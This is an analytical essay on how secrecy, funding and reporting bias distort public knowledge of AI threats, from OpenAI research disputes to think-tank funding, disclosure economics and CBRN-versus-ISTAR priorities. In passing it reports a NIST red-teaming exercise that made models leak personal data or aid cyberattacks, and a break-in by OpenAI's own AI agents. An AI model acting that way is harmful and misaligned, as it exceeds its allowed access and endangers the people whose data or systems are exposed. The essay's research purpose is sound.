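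The complaints became sharper in 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* cites sources who told *WIRED* that Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September and wrote in a farewell message that his team faced a tension between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other team member had left. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that OpenAI had reportedly become more guarded about negative findings, such as data on jobs that AI might replace. It also reports that the chief economist answers to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, who made his name in political damage control.

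In spring 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Lehane had killed or sidelined five lines of research: AI's environmental impact, the gender gap among ChatGPT users, the divide between urban and rural users, how ChatGPT steers people's career choices, and long-run economic forecasts. Saunders notes that this claim came from anonymous sources, although most of the article's sources were named. Lehane told the newspaper, "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics." The anonymous sources described a different rule, that the company would release nothing about a problem until it had a solution.

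OpenAI has published some unwelcome findings. Its economists estimated that 18 percent of jobs face a high near-term risk from AI, according to National Review's *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs*. In *The “How” and “Why”*, OpenAI's economic research team explains its choice of topics, which include layoffs and the distribution of economic power. The company's 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT*, which Cunningham co-wrote, had already addressed one of the five supposedly abandoned subjects, the gender balance of users. It estimated the balance from users' first names and found that the early majority of men had disappeared.

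OpenAI does publish some bad news, but it may release problems only with solutions attached. *The AI jobs transition framework* presents the company's findings together with its ideas for industrial policy, as one would expect if OpenAI followed such a rule. Under that rule, the company would quickly publish problems that have a convenient remedy and delay those that might require it to sell less.

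Concern for reputation can also encourage candour. Saunders points to Anthropic, which published research on users who regretted taking Claude's advice and on junior engineers who understood their work less well after using its coding tool. He thinks the company has built its brand partly on publishing bad results. A company with that brand has a reason to publish embarrassing facts about its users, but not necessarily about its government customers.

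The most recent dispute concerns what staff may tell outsiders. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in October for what it called a "breach of trust". Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the evaluators OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its own AI agents. The three feared that their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

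Outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, colleagues may have become more cautious, because the company did not explain publicly what the researchers had shared. An employee who doesn't know what is allowed will probably avoid anything that might not be. That is how most of Kempner's interviewees had learned what not to study, but nobody has yet shown that OpenAI's remaining researchers changed their work.

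### Which customers appear in usage studies

AI companies also publish studies of how people use their models. These could reveal uses that outsiders would not think to ask about, but early studies covered mainly consumers. Strauss and colleagues complained that Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations without exposing individual users, left out businesses that connect their own software to Claude. *How People Use ChatGPT* covered only consumer accounts.

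Both companies have since partly filled this gap. In September 2025, Anthropic added business traffic to its Economic Index, a series of reports on the use of Claude. OpenAI's economists now analyse enterprise data in a series called B2B Signals. The traffic in Anthropic's 2025 report came from customers who connect to Anthropic directly, so it did not include the Pentagon's use of Claude Gov. A careful study of such traffic may describe programmers and marketers accurately but omit intelligence analysts.

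Anthropic cannot analyse prompts it never sees, but both companies know they have military customers and could state in each study which contracts and platforms the data exclude. Readers would then know that a study of "how people use Claude" covers only some of the people who use it.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard from researchers at Stanford and other universities, suggests that disclosure has got worse. In the December 2025 edition, the average score fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 a year earlier. The researchers had added companies and changed some of the questions, so the two averages are not strictly comparable. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models. The largest American developers scored in the middle. The researchers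 suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little to gain from a high one.

### An unpublished government study

Government agencies don't sell products, but they depend on politicians for their budgets and leadership. In autumn 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, helped run a red-teaming exercise, in which researchers attack AI systems to find their weaknesses. The researchers found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, *WIRED* reported. Some systems would disclose personal data or give guidance for cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. NIST never published the finished report.

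One participant confirms this in a post on a Williams College website, *unofficial publication* (2025), and invites readers to draw their own conclusions from the date, January 2025, the month Donald Trump returned to office. Several people familiar with the matter told *WIRED* that officials withheld the findings to avoid a conflict with the incoming administration. The Commerce Department and NIST declined to comment.

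If those sources are right, the officials acted on a guess about what their next superiors would want. The guess may have been wrong, since the new administration's AI action plan, published in July 2025, called for this kind of testing. Self-censorship like this can remove more than any censor would, because cautious people allow for a margin of error.

Party politics may not be the whole explanation. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden too, and compared the situation with the suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. The exercise also reflected badly on NIST, because some categories in its risk framework reportedly proved too vague to use. The report described working attacks, which might have justified withholding some methods for a while, but not the whole report for months. Neither agency has publicly given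 this reason.

It is well established that NIST withheld the report, but the claims about its motive come from unnamed sources. The public heard about it because the agency had invited outsiders to take part, and they could talk about their work without risking a government job. A study by NIST's own staff might have been withheld without anyone noticing.

Some government bodies publicly criticise other parts of the government. The Government Accountability Office, for example, has published critical reports on the Pentagon's management of AI. It works for Congress, not the president, so its staff do not depend on the same people as the officials they examine.

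### Who pays for think tanks

Most think tanks depend on grants, contracts and donations. The broadest figures come from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that argues for a more restrained American foreign policy and so has a stake in the subject. Its Think Tank Funding Tracker, launched in January 2025, covers the 50 leading American foreign-policy think tanks from 2019. Over about five years, they received more than $110 million from foreign governments and more than $34 million from large Pentagon contractors. The US government gave at least $1.49 billion, of which about $1.4 billion went to the RAND Corporation. More than a third of the think tanks disclosed no donors.

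These sums paid for work on every subject, not just AI, and the tracker has no separate total for AI companies. The figures understate philanthropy's part in AI policy. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave $55 million to launch Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2019 and more than $15 million to RAND in 2023 for work that included AI. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. The funder has long been interested in catastrophic risks, so its grants would tend to increase think tanks' attention to engineered pandemics and rogue AI even if it never commented on a draft.

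Some institutes have rules against improper influence. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (2024) states that the institute "does not accept funding that could compromise the integrity of its research". The policy is sensible, but outsiders can't judge it without knowing which offers the institute has refused. A funder can also steer the choice of research questions, as the tobacco companies did, without compromising any single report.

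### Whether funding predicts topics

Outside AI, there is good evidence that funding influences research. Fabbri and colleagues (2018) reviewed 36 studies of how corporate sponsorship affects research agendas, mostly in medicine and nutrition, and found that sponsorship drew researchers towards questions about products that companies could sell. For think tanks, the evidence is mainly testimony. Egeland and Pelopidas (2022) interviewed analysts and grant managers who work on nuclear weapons policy, some of whom described self-censorship at institutes that take money from donors with a stake in that policy.

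No published study seems to have tested whether a think tank's funding predicts which AI risks, or whose uses of AI, it writes about. Simply comparing institutes would not settle the question. If those with Pentagon money wrote less about American cyber operations than others did, the money might have changed their agenda, or the Pentagon might have chosen institutes that already had little interest in the subject. A better test would follow the same institutes over time to see whether their choice of subjects changes when a large grant begins and reverts when it ends. Researchers would have to sort the reports by actor as well as by topic. They would also have to leave out the third of institutes that disclose no donors, which may well be the ones most worth testing.

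Defenders of the present system can point out that funders often pay for work that contradicts them. RAND received money from Open Philanthropy in 2023, and in January 2024 it published the experiment in which a language model gave no significant help to people planning a biological attack. That result was unlikely to please a donor worried about AI and pandemics. OpenAI gave METR access to investigate its agents' break-in, and METR published a detailed report. The Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the McGovern Foundation supported Strauss and colleagues' criticism of the AI companies.

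These examples are evidence against the idea that funders buy conclusions, but they are less reassuring about the choice of subjects. The three foundations paid for criticism of AI companies, not of foundations, and OpenAI had already disclosed the break-in itself when it gave METR access. RAND reached an unexpected answer to a question its donor already wanted people to study. A harder test of a funder's tolerance would be a report on a subject the funder would rather nobody raised, such as a Pentagon-funded study of how often American agencies use AI to break into foreign networks. If such a study exists, it is probably classified, so even a funder who welcomes criticism in private may contribute nothing to the public record.

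## How missing reports bias a threat estimate

Secrecy, business interests and fear of imitation all lower the chance that an operation appears in a public report. If they lowered it equally for every side, readers would underestimate the number of operations but still get each side's share about right. The estimated shares are biased when the chance of being reported differs between sides.

### The odds formula

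Suppose a country's rivals run R operations in a year and its own side, meaning its agencies and allies, runs S. A rival operation has a reporting probability of p, and an operation by its own side has one of q. On average, the public sees R × p operations by rivals and S × q by its own side. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds that a reader observes:

(R × p) / (S × q) = (R / S) × (p / q)

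The observed odds equal the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the reporting probabilities.

In an invented example, rivals and the public's own side each run 100 operations, and the chance that an operation is reported is 40 percent for rivals and 5 percent for the public's own side. The public sees 40 operations by rivals and five by its own side, so rivals seem responsible for 89 percent of operations when the true figure is 50 percent. The estimate is wrong even if all 45 reports are accurate, so checking their accuracy would not reveal the bias.

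Several stages of filtering can create a large gap between the operations that happen and those that are reported, even if no single stage is badly skewed. Before an operation appears in a report, someone outside has to notice it, analyse it, get permission to publish and decide to go ahead. An operation with an 80 percent chance of passing each of these four stages has a 41 percent chance of passing them all. If the chance at each stage is 47 percent, the overall chance is 5 percent.

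Collecting more reports doesn't remove the bias either. With 45 reports, the usual 95 percent margin of error puts the rivals' share between 80 and 98 percent. With 4,500 reports in the same proportions, the range narrows to between 88 and 90 percent. The larger sample gives a more precise estimate of what gets published, so readers may become more confident in the wrong answer.

The formula also assumes that investigators blame the right side. If they mistake one of the five for a rival's work, the count becomes 41 to 4 and the rivals' apparent share rises to 91 percent.

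### Correcting the count

If the reporting probabilities are known, dividing each count by its own probability gives the true numbers, 40 / 0.40 = 100 and 5 / 0.05 = 100. Medical researchers use the same correction when some patients are missing from a study. *Applying quantitative bias analysis to estimate the plausible effects of selection bias*, a reanalysis of an osteoarthritis trial, starts from 159 patients in one group who had high pain after six months. Only 12.3 percent of the people eligible for that group had joined the trial and stayed in it, so the 159 represent about 1,293.

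The trial's researchers could calculate the 12.3 percent because they knew how many people were eligible. Nobody has a list of all covert operations, and published counts cannot replace one. *A marginal moment matching approach for fitting endemic-epidemic models* (2020), a study of disease surveillance, concludes that it is generally not feasible to estimate the reporting probability from a series of counts alone. *Graph-Based Prediction Models for Data Debiasing* (2025) describes the same difficulty and cites Colombian data on human-rights violations as an example of reporting bias, which is especially strong in regions with high political suppression.

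The same five reports could come from a small number of operations that often reach the public or from a large number that rarely do. The table keeps the rivals' reporting probability at 0.40, so their true number stays at 100:

| Reporting probability for one's own side | Own operations behind the five reports | Rivals' true share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 250 | 29% |
| 0.05 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.10 | 50 | 67% |
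| 0.20 | 25 | 80% |

Someone who knows only that the probability lies between 0.02 and 0.20 cannot tell which side is more active. The rivals' probability is uncertain too, and if it could be anything from 0.30 to 0.60, their true share could be anywhere from 21 to 84 percent.

Researchers with missing data can still report how much their estimate changes under different assumptions. In *Quantifying selection bias due to unobserved patients in pharmacoepidemiologic studies*, Bokern, Rentsch and colleagues (2026) compared two inhaler treatments among people with chronic lung disease who were hospitalised with Covid-19. Some severely ill people never reached hospital, so hospital data alone could mislead. The researchers knew how many of these people had died but not how many had recovered, so they tried four assumptions about the missing group. The corrected odds ratio for death ranged from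 0.81 to 1.28, where 1 means no difference between the treatments. None of the four results was clearly different from 1, so their conclusion held under all four assumptions. A threat analyst could do the same, but would have nothing as reliable as a death registry to constrain the assumptions.

Knowing a limit on the reporting bias can also be enough to set a minimum for the true risk. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) studies databases in which people report harm from a system, such as a lender's algorithm or a vaccine. Suppose a group's share of the reports is 1.75 times its share of the population, and the group over-reports by no more than 25 percent compared with the average. Its true risk must be at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average, even if nobody knows the exact reporting rates.

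The same reasoning applies to the invented operations, where the observed odds are 8 to 1. If readers can agree that a rival's operation is at most four times as likely to be reported as any other operation, the true odds are at least 2 to 1, and rivals run most of the operations. If the ratio could be eight or more, readers can't conclude from the record that rivals run more than half. Commercial security firms traced 35 of 40 campaigns against civil society to China, Russia or Iran, which is odds of 7 to 1. If those three countries actually ran only half of all such campaigns, theirs would have to be seven times as likely to be reported as the others. People who disagree about the threat can argue about whether a ratio that large is believable, which is a narrower question than how many secret operations exist.

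### What an absence of reports is worth

Readers often treat a lack of reports as evidence that nothing happened. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely each operation is to be reported. If an actor is expected to run n operations, and each is independently reported with probability q, the chance of seeing no reports is e^(−n × q), where e is about 2.718. This formula comes from the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of separate events.

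For ten expected operations, the chance that none is reported is about 61 percent if each has a 0.05 probability of being reported, and about 2 percent if that probability is 0.40. Suppose a reader thinks an allied agency is equally likely to have run about ten AI-assisted break-ins last year or none. A year without reports should lower the reader's estimate that it ran about ten from 50 percent to 38 percent at the lower reporting probability, and to 2 percent at the higher one. The absence of reports is therefore much stronger evidence of inactivity for an actor whose operations are more likely to be reported.

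In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) calls a signal neutral if it leaves a person's beliefs unchanged, whatever those beliefs were. His example of good news is a period in which a system with an unknown failure rate does not fail. But this depends on noticing failures when they occur. If the probability of reporting a failure is zero, a period without reports is neutral, however long it lasts.

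Missing reports can therefore support different conclusions about different kinds of operation by the same government. The lack of American cases in Anthropic's threat reports is almost no evidence about Claude Gov, which the company cannot monitor, but somewhat better evidence about contractors with ordinary accounts.

Assuming that reports are independent can also make silence look more reassuring than it is. Secret programmes often come to light all at once, through one leaked file or one lawsuit. If ten operations each have an independent 40 percent chance of being reported, the chance of seeing no reports is about 0.6 percent. If they can only come to light together, through a single leak that has a 40 percent chance of happening, the chance of seeing no reports is 60 percent.

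### Why readers cannot simply assume the worst

One response is to treat anyone who stays silent as guilty. Economists have a serious argument for this, called unravelling. Smith illustrates it in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* with students who can choose whether to show an employer their grade averages, which are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose only those with 3.8 or more show their grades. The employer will assume that a silent student has the average of the rest, 2.9, so everyone above 2.9 gains by disclosing. Once they do, the average of the silent students falls to 2.45, and everyone above that discloses too. This continues until only the worst student has nothing to gain from disclosure.

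Milgrom proved a general version in which a salesman may conceal facts about a product but may not lie. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming whatever the salesman leaves out is as bad as it could be, and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything relevant. Milgrom notes that the economist Sanford Grossman had made essentially the same argument in 1980.

Milgrom points out that his model lets the buyer verify the salesman's statement "I have reported everything I know." A buyer who cannot verify it does not know whether the salesman is hiding anything. If voters could infer bad results from silence about AI, as buyers do in the model, they would assume that a ministry with an unpublished error rate had a terrible one. Any ministry with a mediocre rate would then publish it, and the public would not need freedom-of-information laws.

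Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. In his model, a manager sometimes has no information and cannot prove that he has none. Investors who assumed the worst would misjudge these uninformed managers, so they allow for both ignorance and concealment when a manager is silent. As *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains, this lets people with sufficiently bad news hide among those with no news.

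It is possible to calculate how much they hide. Suppose a sender's information has a value between 0 (very embarrassing) and 1 (very creditable), with every value equally likely, and the sender wants the audience to think the value is high. Let u be the chance that the sender is uninformed, and T the value below which an informed sender stays silent. The silent group then contains:

- uninformed senders, who make up u of all senders and whose average value is 0.5
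- informed senders who are hiding something, who make up (1 − u) × T of all senders and whose average value is T / 2.

A sender with exactly the value T must be indifferent between speaking and staying silent, so T has to equal the average value of the silent group. Working this out gives

(1 − u) × T² + 2 × u × T − u = 0

If senders have a 50 percent chance of being informed, T is 0.41, so informed senders stay silent about any value below that. T falls to 0.24 if the chance is 90 percent, and to 0.09 if it is 99 percent. The unravelling argument covers the limiting case, in which everyone knows the sender is informed.

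The share of silent senders who are concealing something changes even more. It is 29 percent when half of senders are informed, so an audience that accused every silent sender of concealment would be wrong about most of them. It rises to 68 percent when 90 percent of senders are informed. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) states the general principle that, for a given threshold, silence is more likely to reflect concealment when the sender is more likely to be informed.

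Later events can expose a sender who was hiding information. In *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, Jung and Kwon (1988) consider investors who learn bad news from another source. Managers then disclose that things are not as bad as the investors feared, which reveals that the managers had been withholding information. Suppose a newspaper reports that a ministry's targeting software is wrong 20 percent of the time, and the ministry answers the same day that its own tests last year found 12 percent. The answer may be true and even reassuring, but it also reveals that the ministry had tested the software and withheld the result.

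### Where classification differs from Dye's model

Classification resembles Dye's case because outsiders can't tell whether a silent agency has nothing to say or is not allowed to speak. An agency that has never used AI to break into a network and one that does so every week may both decline to comment. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) describes Dye's silent sender as "uninformed or unable to disclose", which covers an official bound by secrecy rules.

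The resemblance breaks down because the chance of being unable to disclose is fixed in these models and has nothing to do with the information itself. Officials classify a document because of its contents, so the blocked cases are not a random sample. In the uniform example, suppose every sender is informed but classification prevents half of them from speaking. The results depend on which half:

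| What officials classify | What the others do | Average value behind a silence |
|---|---|---|
| A random half | Disclose values above 0.41 | 0.41 |
| The more embarrassing half | Disclose everything | 0.25 |
| The more creditable half | Disclose nothing | 0.50 |

If officials classify the most creditable operations, perhaps because those worked best and the agency wants to repeat them, silence starts to look like a good sign. Officials with embarrassing cases then have no reason to disclose them. An audience that doesn't know which cases officials tend to classify cannot work out how suspicious to be of silence.

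The models also assume that everyone agrees on what counts as good news. A higher share price suits every investor, but an agency that reveals a successful break-in may please some voters, anger others and warn its target. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) discusses uncertainty about an audience's preferences as another reason for firms to stay silent. An agency with several audiences may find silence safest even when it has nothing to be ashamed of.

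Silence also harms an agency less than it harms a firm. In the argument for unravelling, a firm is forced to disclose what it knows because saying nothing lowers its share price. An intelligence service with a secret budget may lose nothing if outsiders suspect the worst, so even readers who reason perfectly could learn no more from it.

Redactions by AI companies need a different model, because readers can see that something has been withheld. Smith's lecture gives the similar example of firms that redact contracts in their filings to the US financial regulator, and suggests that the harm disclosure would do to the firm explains such cases better than ignorance does. On the same scale from 0 to 1, if disclosure lowers the sender's payoff by 0.1, for instance by helping a competitor, the sender stays silent about values below 0.2. When Anthropic redacted METR's evidence, readers could tell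 that the evidence existed, so the sensible question was whether disclosure would have been as harmful as the company said.

### Whether people discount silence enough

Real readers seem to be less careful than the readers in these models. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple game in which senders decided whether to show private information to receivers. Participants also reported their beliefs, so the researchers could compare those beliefs with the participants' own actions and with what the other side did.

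Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest, so the unravelling that leads to full disclosure was incomplete. The amount they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders left out unless they got repeated feedback. Their actions matched their stated beliefs, which suggests that they misjudged what silence meant rather than failed to act on a correct judgement.

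A hypothetical game shows how ignoring silence biases a guess. A sender draws a whole number from 1 to 5 and either reveals it or says nothing. The sender wants the receiver to guess high, while the receiver wants to guess correctly. If the receiver ignores silence and guesses 3, the middle of the range, a sender with a 1 or a 2 will say nothing. The hidden numbers then average 1.5, half the receiver's guess. A somewhat more suspicious receiver who guesses 2.25 is still too high by 0.75 on average, because senders still hide the same two numbers.

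The laboratory finding is about how people reason and doesn't measure how often voters misread threat reports. It is still relevant because readers of those reports have a harder task than the participants did. They don't know whether the author had anything to disclose, and they rarely get the feedback that helped in the experiment. Reuters reported on the Pentagon's vaccine campaign in the Philippines about three years after it ended, too late for most people to connect it with what they had assumed at the time.

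People may also be less suspicious when suspicion is unpleasant. Hagenbach and Saucet (2025), in *Motivated Skepticism*, ran disclosure games in which the hidden information was either neutral or relevant to the receiver's self-image. Receivers were significantly less sceptical when a sceptical conclusion threatened their self-image, and no more sceptical than usual when it flattered them. If national pride works in the same way, citizens will not be suspicious enough of their own government's silence. The experiment did not test that, and many people distrust their own government more than any other.

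### How the error grows

Most people who write about AI threats have not investigated an attack. They read earlier reports, choose some cases and pass them on. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) models such a chain, in which the evidence that later senders can disclose depends on what earlier ones chose to disclose. Even a reviewer who wants to be fair can choose only among the cases that earlier writers passed on.

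Suppose a reviewer starts with 40 published operations by rivals and five by the reviewer's own side. The five seem marginal to the reviewer, who gives each a 25 percent chance of a mention, compared with 50 percent for each of the 40. The rivals' apparent share then rises from 89 to about 94 percent. If a second reviewer works only from the first review and selects in the same way, the share reaches about 97 percent, and there is a 72 percent chance that none of the five cases remains. A reader of the second review would probably conclude that only rivals do such things, even though no one suppressed anything and every case in the review is true.

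Repetition can make thin evidence look strong. If six reports describe the same Chinese operation, an analyst who counts reports will record six operations instead of one. Analysts can avoid this by tracing each claim back to the first investigation and counting operations rather than reports. This removes the duplicates but does not recover anything the first investigators missed.

Forecasts have a similar problem, because someone has to decide which predictions came true. Suppose a forecasting contest asks whether the next operation to be publicly attributed will be a rival's. In the invented example, the right answer is 89 percent. A forecaster who correctly believes that both sides are equally active, but forgets about reporting, will answer 50 percent. On the Brier scale, which measures average squared error, the expected score is about 0.10 for an answer of 89 percent and 0.25 for 50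 percent, and lower is better. These scores are correct for the question asked, but if a minister reads the 89 percent as the share of attacks that rivals carry out, the forecasters' good record will make that mistake more convincing.

Language models learn from the same public text. If a model is trained on eight accounts of rivals' operations for each account of an allied one, its answer may well have a similar skew when an analyst asks who uses AI for hacking. If the analyst publishes that answer, it can become training data for the next model. This doesn't show that the skew has already affected AI policy, and developers do try to correct for skewed data in other areas.

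Investigators recognise a group more easily once someone has described it, and detection software could add to that bias. A program trained on 40 examples of rivals' methods and five examples of allies' methods will probably recognise the rivals' methods more reliably. Investigators who rely on its alerts will then find more of the rivals' operations, which will become the next training examples. Developers could give the rarer examples more weight, but they would need to know how likely each side's operations are to be reported to choose the right weights.

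## Have the omissions changed what policy attends to?

A skewed public record would matter less if policymakers set their priorities from other sources. To show that omissions have changed policy, a critic has to establish both that a subject received too little attention and that missing information was the reason. The best-known argument of this kind concerns the dangers of CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and of ISTAR, the military work of finding and tracking targets.

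### The claim that CBRN crowded out ISTAR

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, start from the fact that armed forces can adapt commercial general-purpose models. They write that debate about the security risks of these models has "overwhelmingly focused" on a few dangers, above all whether AI could help someone make CBRN weapons. That worry led policymakers towards requiring developers to report models trained with a great deal of computing power and limiting the release of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. In their view, these measures addressed a hypothetical weapon but did little about ISTAR, where AI was already in use and spreading, and where mistakes kill civilians.

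Khlaaf and colleagues' main example is the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. It required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetical operations, or 10^23 if they trained it primarily on biological sequence data. Suppose one company used 10^24 operations to train a model on genetic sequences, and another used the same amount to train a model that picks people out of drone footage. Only the first company would have had to report its model. The order set no lower threshold for faces, locations or phone records, although personal data plays roughly the same role in targeting as genetic data does in biological weapons. Khlaaf and colleagues add that almost no model of the time reached 10^26 operations, so the rule did not cover the military uses then under way.

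Khlaaf and her co-authors also argue that the remedies are based on a mistaken view of how military capability spreads. Commercial models learn from data about ordinary people, and an adversary can sometimes extract that data by querying the model, without obtaining the weights. Attackers can also plant false material on web pages that developers use for training. The researchers therefore want personal data kept out of commercial models, and they think governments may have to keep military AI entirely separate from those models.

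The paper argues from examples and doesn't count studies, hearings or laws on either subject, so "overwhelmingly" is an informed impression. Its examples were also weak on general-purpose models in 2024. Lavender and the Gospel were not such models, as the paper acknowledges, and its evidence that general-purpose models were entering ISTAR was mostly proposals and sales pitches, such as a contractor's offer to generate targeting reports from public sources. That part of the case is stronger now that journalists have reported the use of Claude in the war with Iran.

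The executive order is a less convincing example than it first appears. Its definition of risky models covered those that could enable powerful cyberattacks or escape human control, as well as those that could help create CBRN weapons. It also directed officials to write a separate memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI, and the White House published it in October 2024. The government had therefore considered these uses, though a critic could say that the memorandum was too weak.

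The paper also does not show displacement, which would require evidence that ISTAR would have received more attention if people had worried less about CBRN. An example would be a funder dropping a project on targeting to pay for one on pathogens. Without such evidence, it is equally possible that the same people would have ignored ISTAR anyway, or that concern about one danger made officials more willing to listen to warnings about others.

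### Who decides how safe is safe enough

The sequel, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025), concerns standards rather than topics, specifically who decides how much risk a society will accept from a machine. It draws on Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later helped found nuclear risk analysis. Starr thought technologists should calculate the risks and democratic institutions should decide which were acceptable. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the risks of everyday life.

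AI has no agreed limit of this kind. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI companies and safety organisations have used their own judgements instead, and have justified lower standards for military AI by pointing to an arms race with China and to speculative existential risks, a practice the paper calls "safety revisionism". AI developers use terms such as "safety case" more loosely than aircraft and reactor engineers, who mean a demanding body of evidence. The "self-fulfilling prophecy" in the paper's subtitle is that a country which rushes insecure AI into its armed forces for fear of falling behind may give its rival the advantage it feared.

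A skewed threat model can also do harm by exaggerating the rival, which can lower the standard a government applies to its own weapons even if everyone knows that the weapons exist. But this argument is historical and conceptual, and a sceptic would want to see a system that the military approved under a weaker standard than it would have applied before. The US military defines acceptable risk in a standard called MIL-STD-882, but outsiders can't tell how strictly officials apply it to a language model, because the test results are not public.

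### Other explanations for the gap

People who give CBRN priority can reply that attention should follow possible severity as well as present use. If AI adds a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of a pandemic that kills ten million people, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, which would outweigh targeting errors that kill 2,000. If the added chance is one in ten thousand, the expected toll is 1,000, less than that of the targeting errors. Nobody knows the probability to within a factor of ten, so a reasonable person could put either danger first. "Hypothetical" also describes the biological risk less well than it did in 2024, given the results companies have since reported from their own trials.

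This is a good reply to anyone who ranks dangers by how many people they have killed so far. It is a less persuasive reason to neglect ISTAR, which could also be catastrophic. Khlaaf and colleagues cite simulations in which off-the-shelf models often made decisions that escalated a conflict, which would be especially dangerous between nuclear powers. Policymakers should also ask where more attention would prevent the most harm. When a use already exists, they could immediately require its error rates to be reported.

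Military AI also has a large separate literature. The Pentagon has had a directive on autonomous weapons since 2012, and governments have discussed such weapons under the conventional-weapons treaty since 2014. Someone who reads only work on frontier models could easily mistake this division of labour for neglect. But the division still causes problems, because much of the older literature concerns weapons that fire without a human decision, while a chatbot that summarises intelligence for an officer leaves the decision with a person. People who write rules for general-purpose models may never read the military literature, and those who write that literature may know little about why language models invent facts.

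Officials with security clearances may know what the public does not. Members of the congressional intelligence committees receive classified briefings, so they could have a sound threat model even if the public's is distorted. In that case the omissions would damage public debate but not policy. This argument applies best to the US president and Congress. State legislators in California, EU officials and members of the UN's scientific panel all have to work from the public record. Even officials with clearances depend on the agencies for their information, and they can't explain to voters why they ranked one danger above another.

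Neglect can also come from habit. Biosecurity specialists already had institutes and funders when language models arrived, and a researcher can test what a chatbot knows about viruses from a desk. Testing targeting software requires military data and an officer willing to help. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which maps how laws and policies cover AI risks, suggests that uneven coverage may reflect how mature a topic is and whether a technical or legal framework for it already exists. Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, reached a similar conclusion after scoring 21 laws and other instruments against 29 risks on a scale from 0 to 3. Coverage was concentrated on risks that institutions already knew how to handle. Security and conflict averaged 0.73, which is low but above the overall average of 0.64 and third among eight categories. These are one person's scores, but they suggest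 that governance documents don't simply ignore conflict.

### What lists of risks include

The broadest survey of public writing on AI risk is the MIT AI Risk Repository. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected existing frameworks that classify AI risks and sorted their contents. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 entries from 74 documents. Its 24 categories include these, with the share of documents that mention each:

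| Category | Share of documents | Military or intelligence uses that could fall under it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | Software that flags one ethnic group more often |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% | Autonomous weapons, state hacking, CBRN |
| Compromised privacy | 56% | Profiles inferred from personal data |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 56% | A targeting aid that makes mistakes |
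| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 51% | Mass monitoring, covert propaganda |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | A military arms race |
| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 7% | Rival systems that escalate a crisis |

The repository's published percentages can't show whether *Mind the Gap* is right that CBRN received more attention than ISTAR. Weapons and cyberattacks appear in more documents than any other category except discrimination, which seems to count against the claim of neglect. But the category combines autonomous weapons with CBRN and malware, so a document that mentions only nerve gas counts the same as one that mentions only drones. ISTAR has no category of its own, and its parts are spread across at least four rows of the table.

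Slattery and colleagues wanted general frameworks, so they left out documents about a single sector or a single type of risk. A thorough classification of the dangers of military AI would not have qualified. They also excluded documents not in English, and they did not record how likely or severe each risk is. A high percentage means that many authors mention the risk, perhaps only briefly.

The repository is even less informative about which actors are left out, because it records whether a human or an AI system causes each risk, but not which human. People cause 76 percent of the risks in the weapons and cyberattack category, and a reader can't tell how many of those people work for a terrorist group, a rival state or the author's own government. The repository does mention "legitimate" users, in quotation marks, such as military and intelligence agencies, alongside criminals and terrorists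 when it describes dangerous capabilities. Sorting the original entries by actor would be the most direct test for such omissions.

### What laws cover

Legislation is closer to policy than lists of risks are, and it offers strong evidence that Congress has not simply neglected military AI. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* examines 147 AI-related texts that the US Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 111, about three quarters, came from the annual defence authorisation acts. The most common area of application was military and public safety, which includes intelligence and weapons. The act for fiscal 2026, signed in December 2025, has another 37 sections on AI, according to the Observatory's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4*. Congress was therefore legislating about military AI well before the Pentagon's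 dispute with Anthropic became public.

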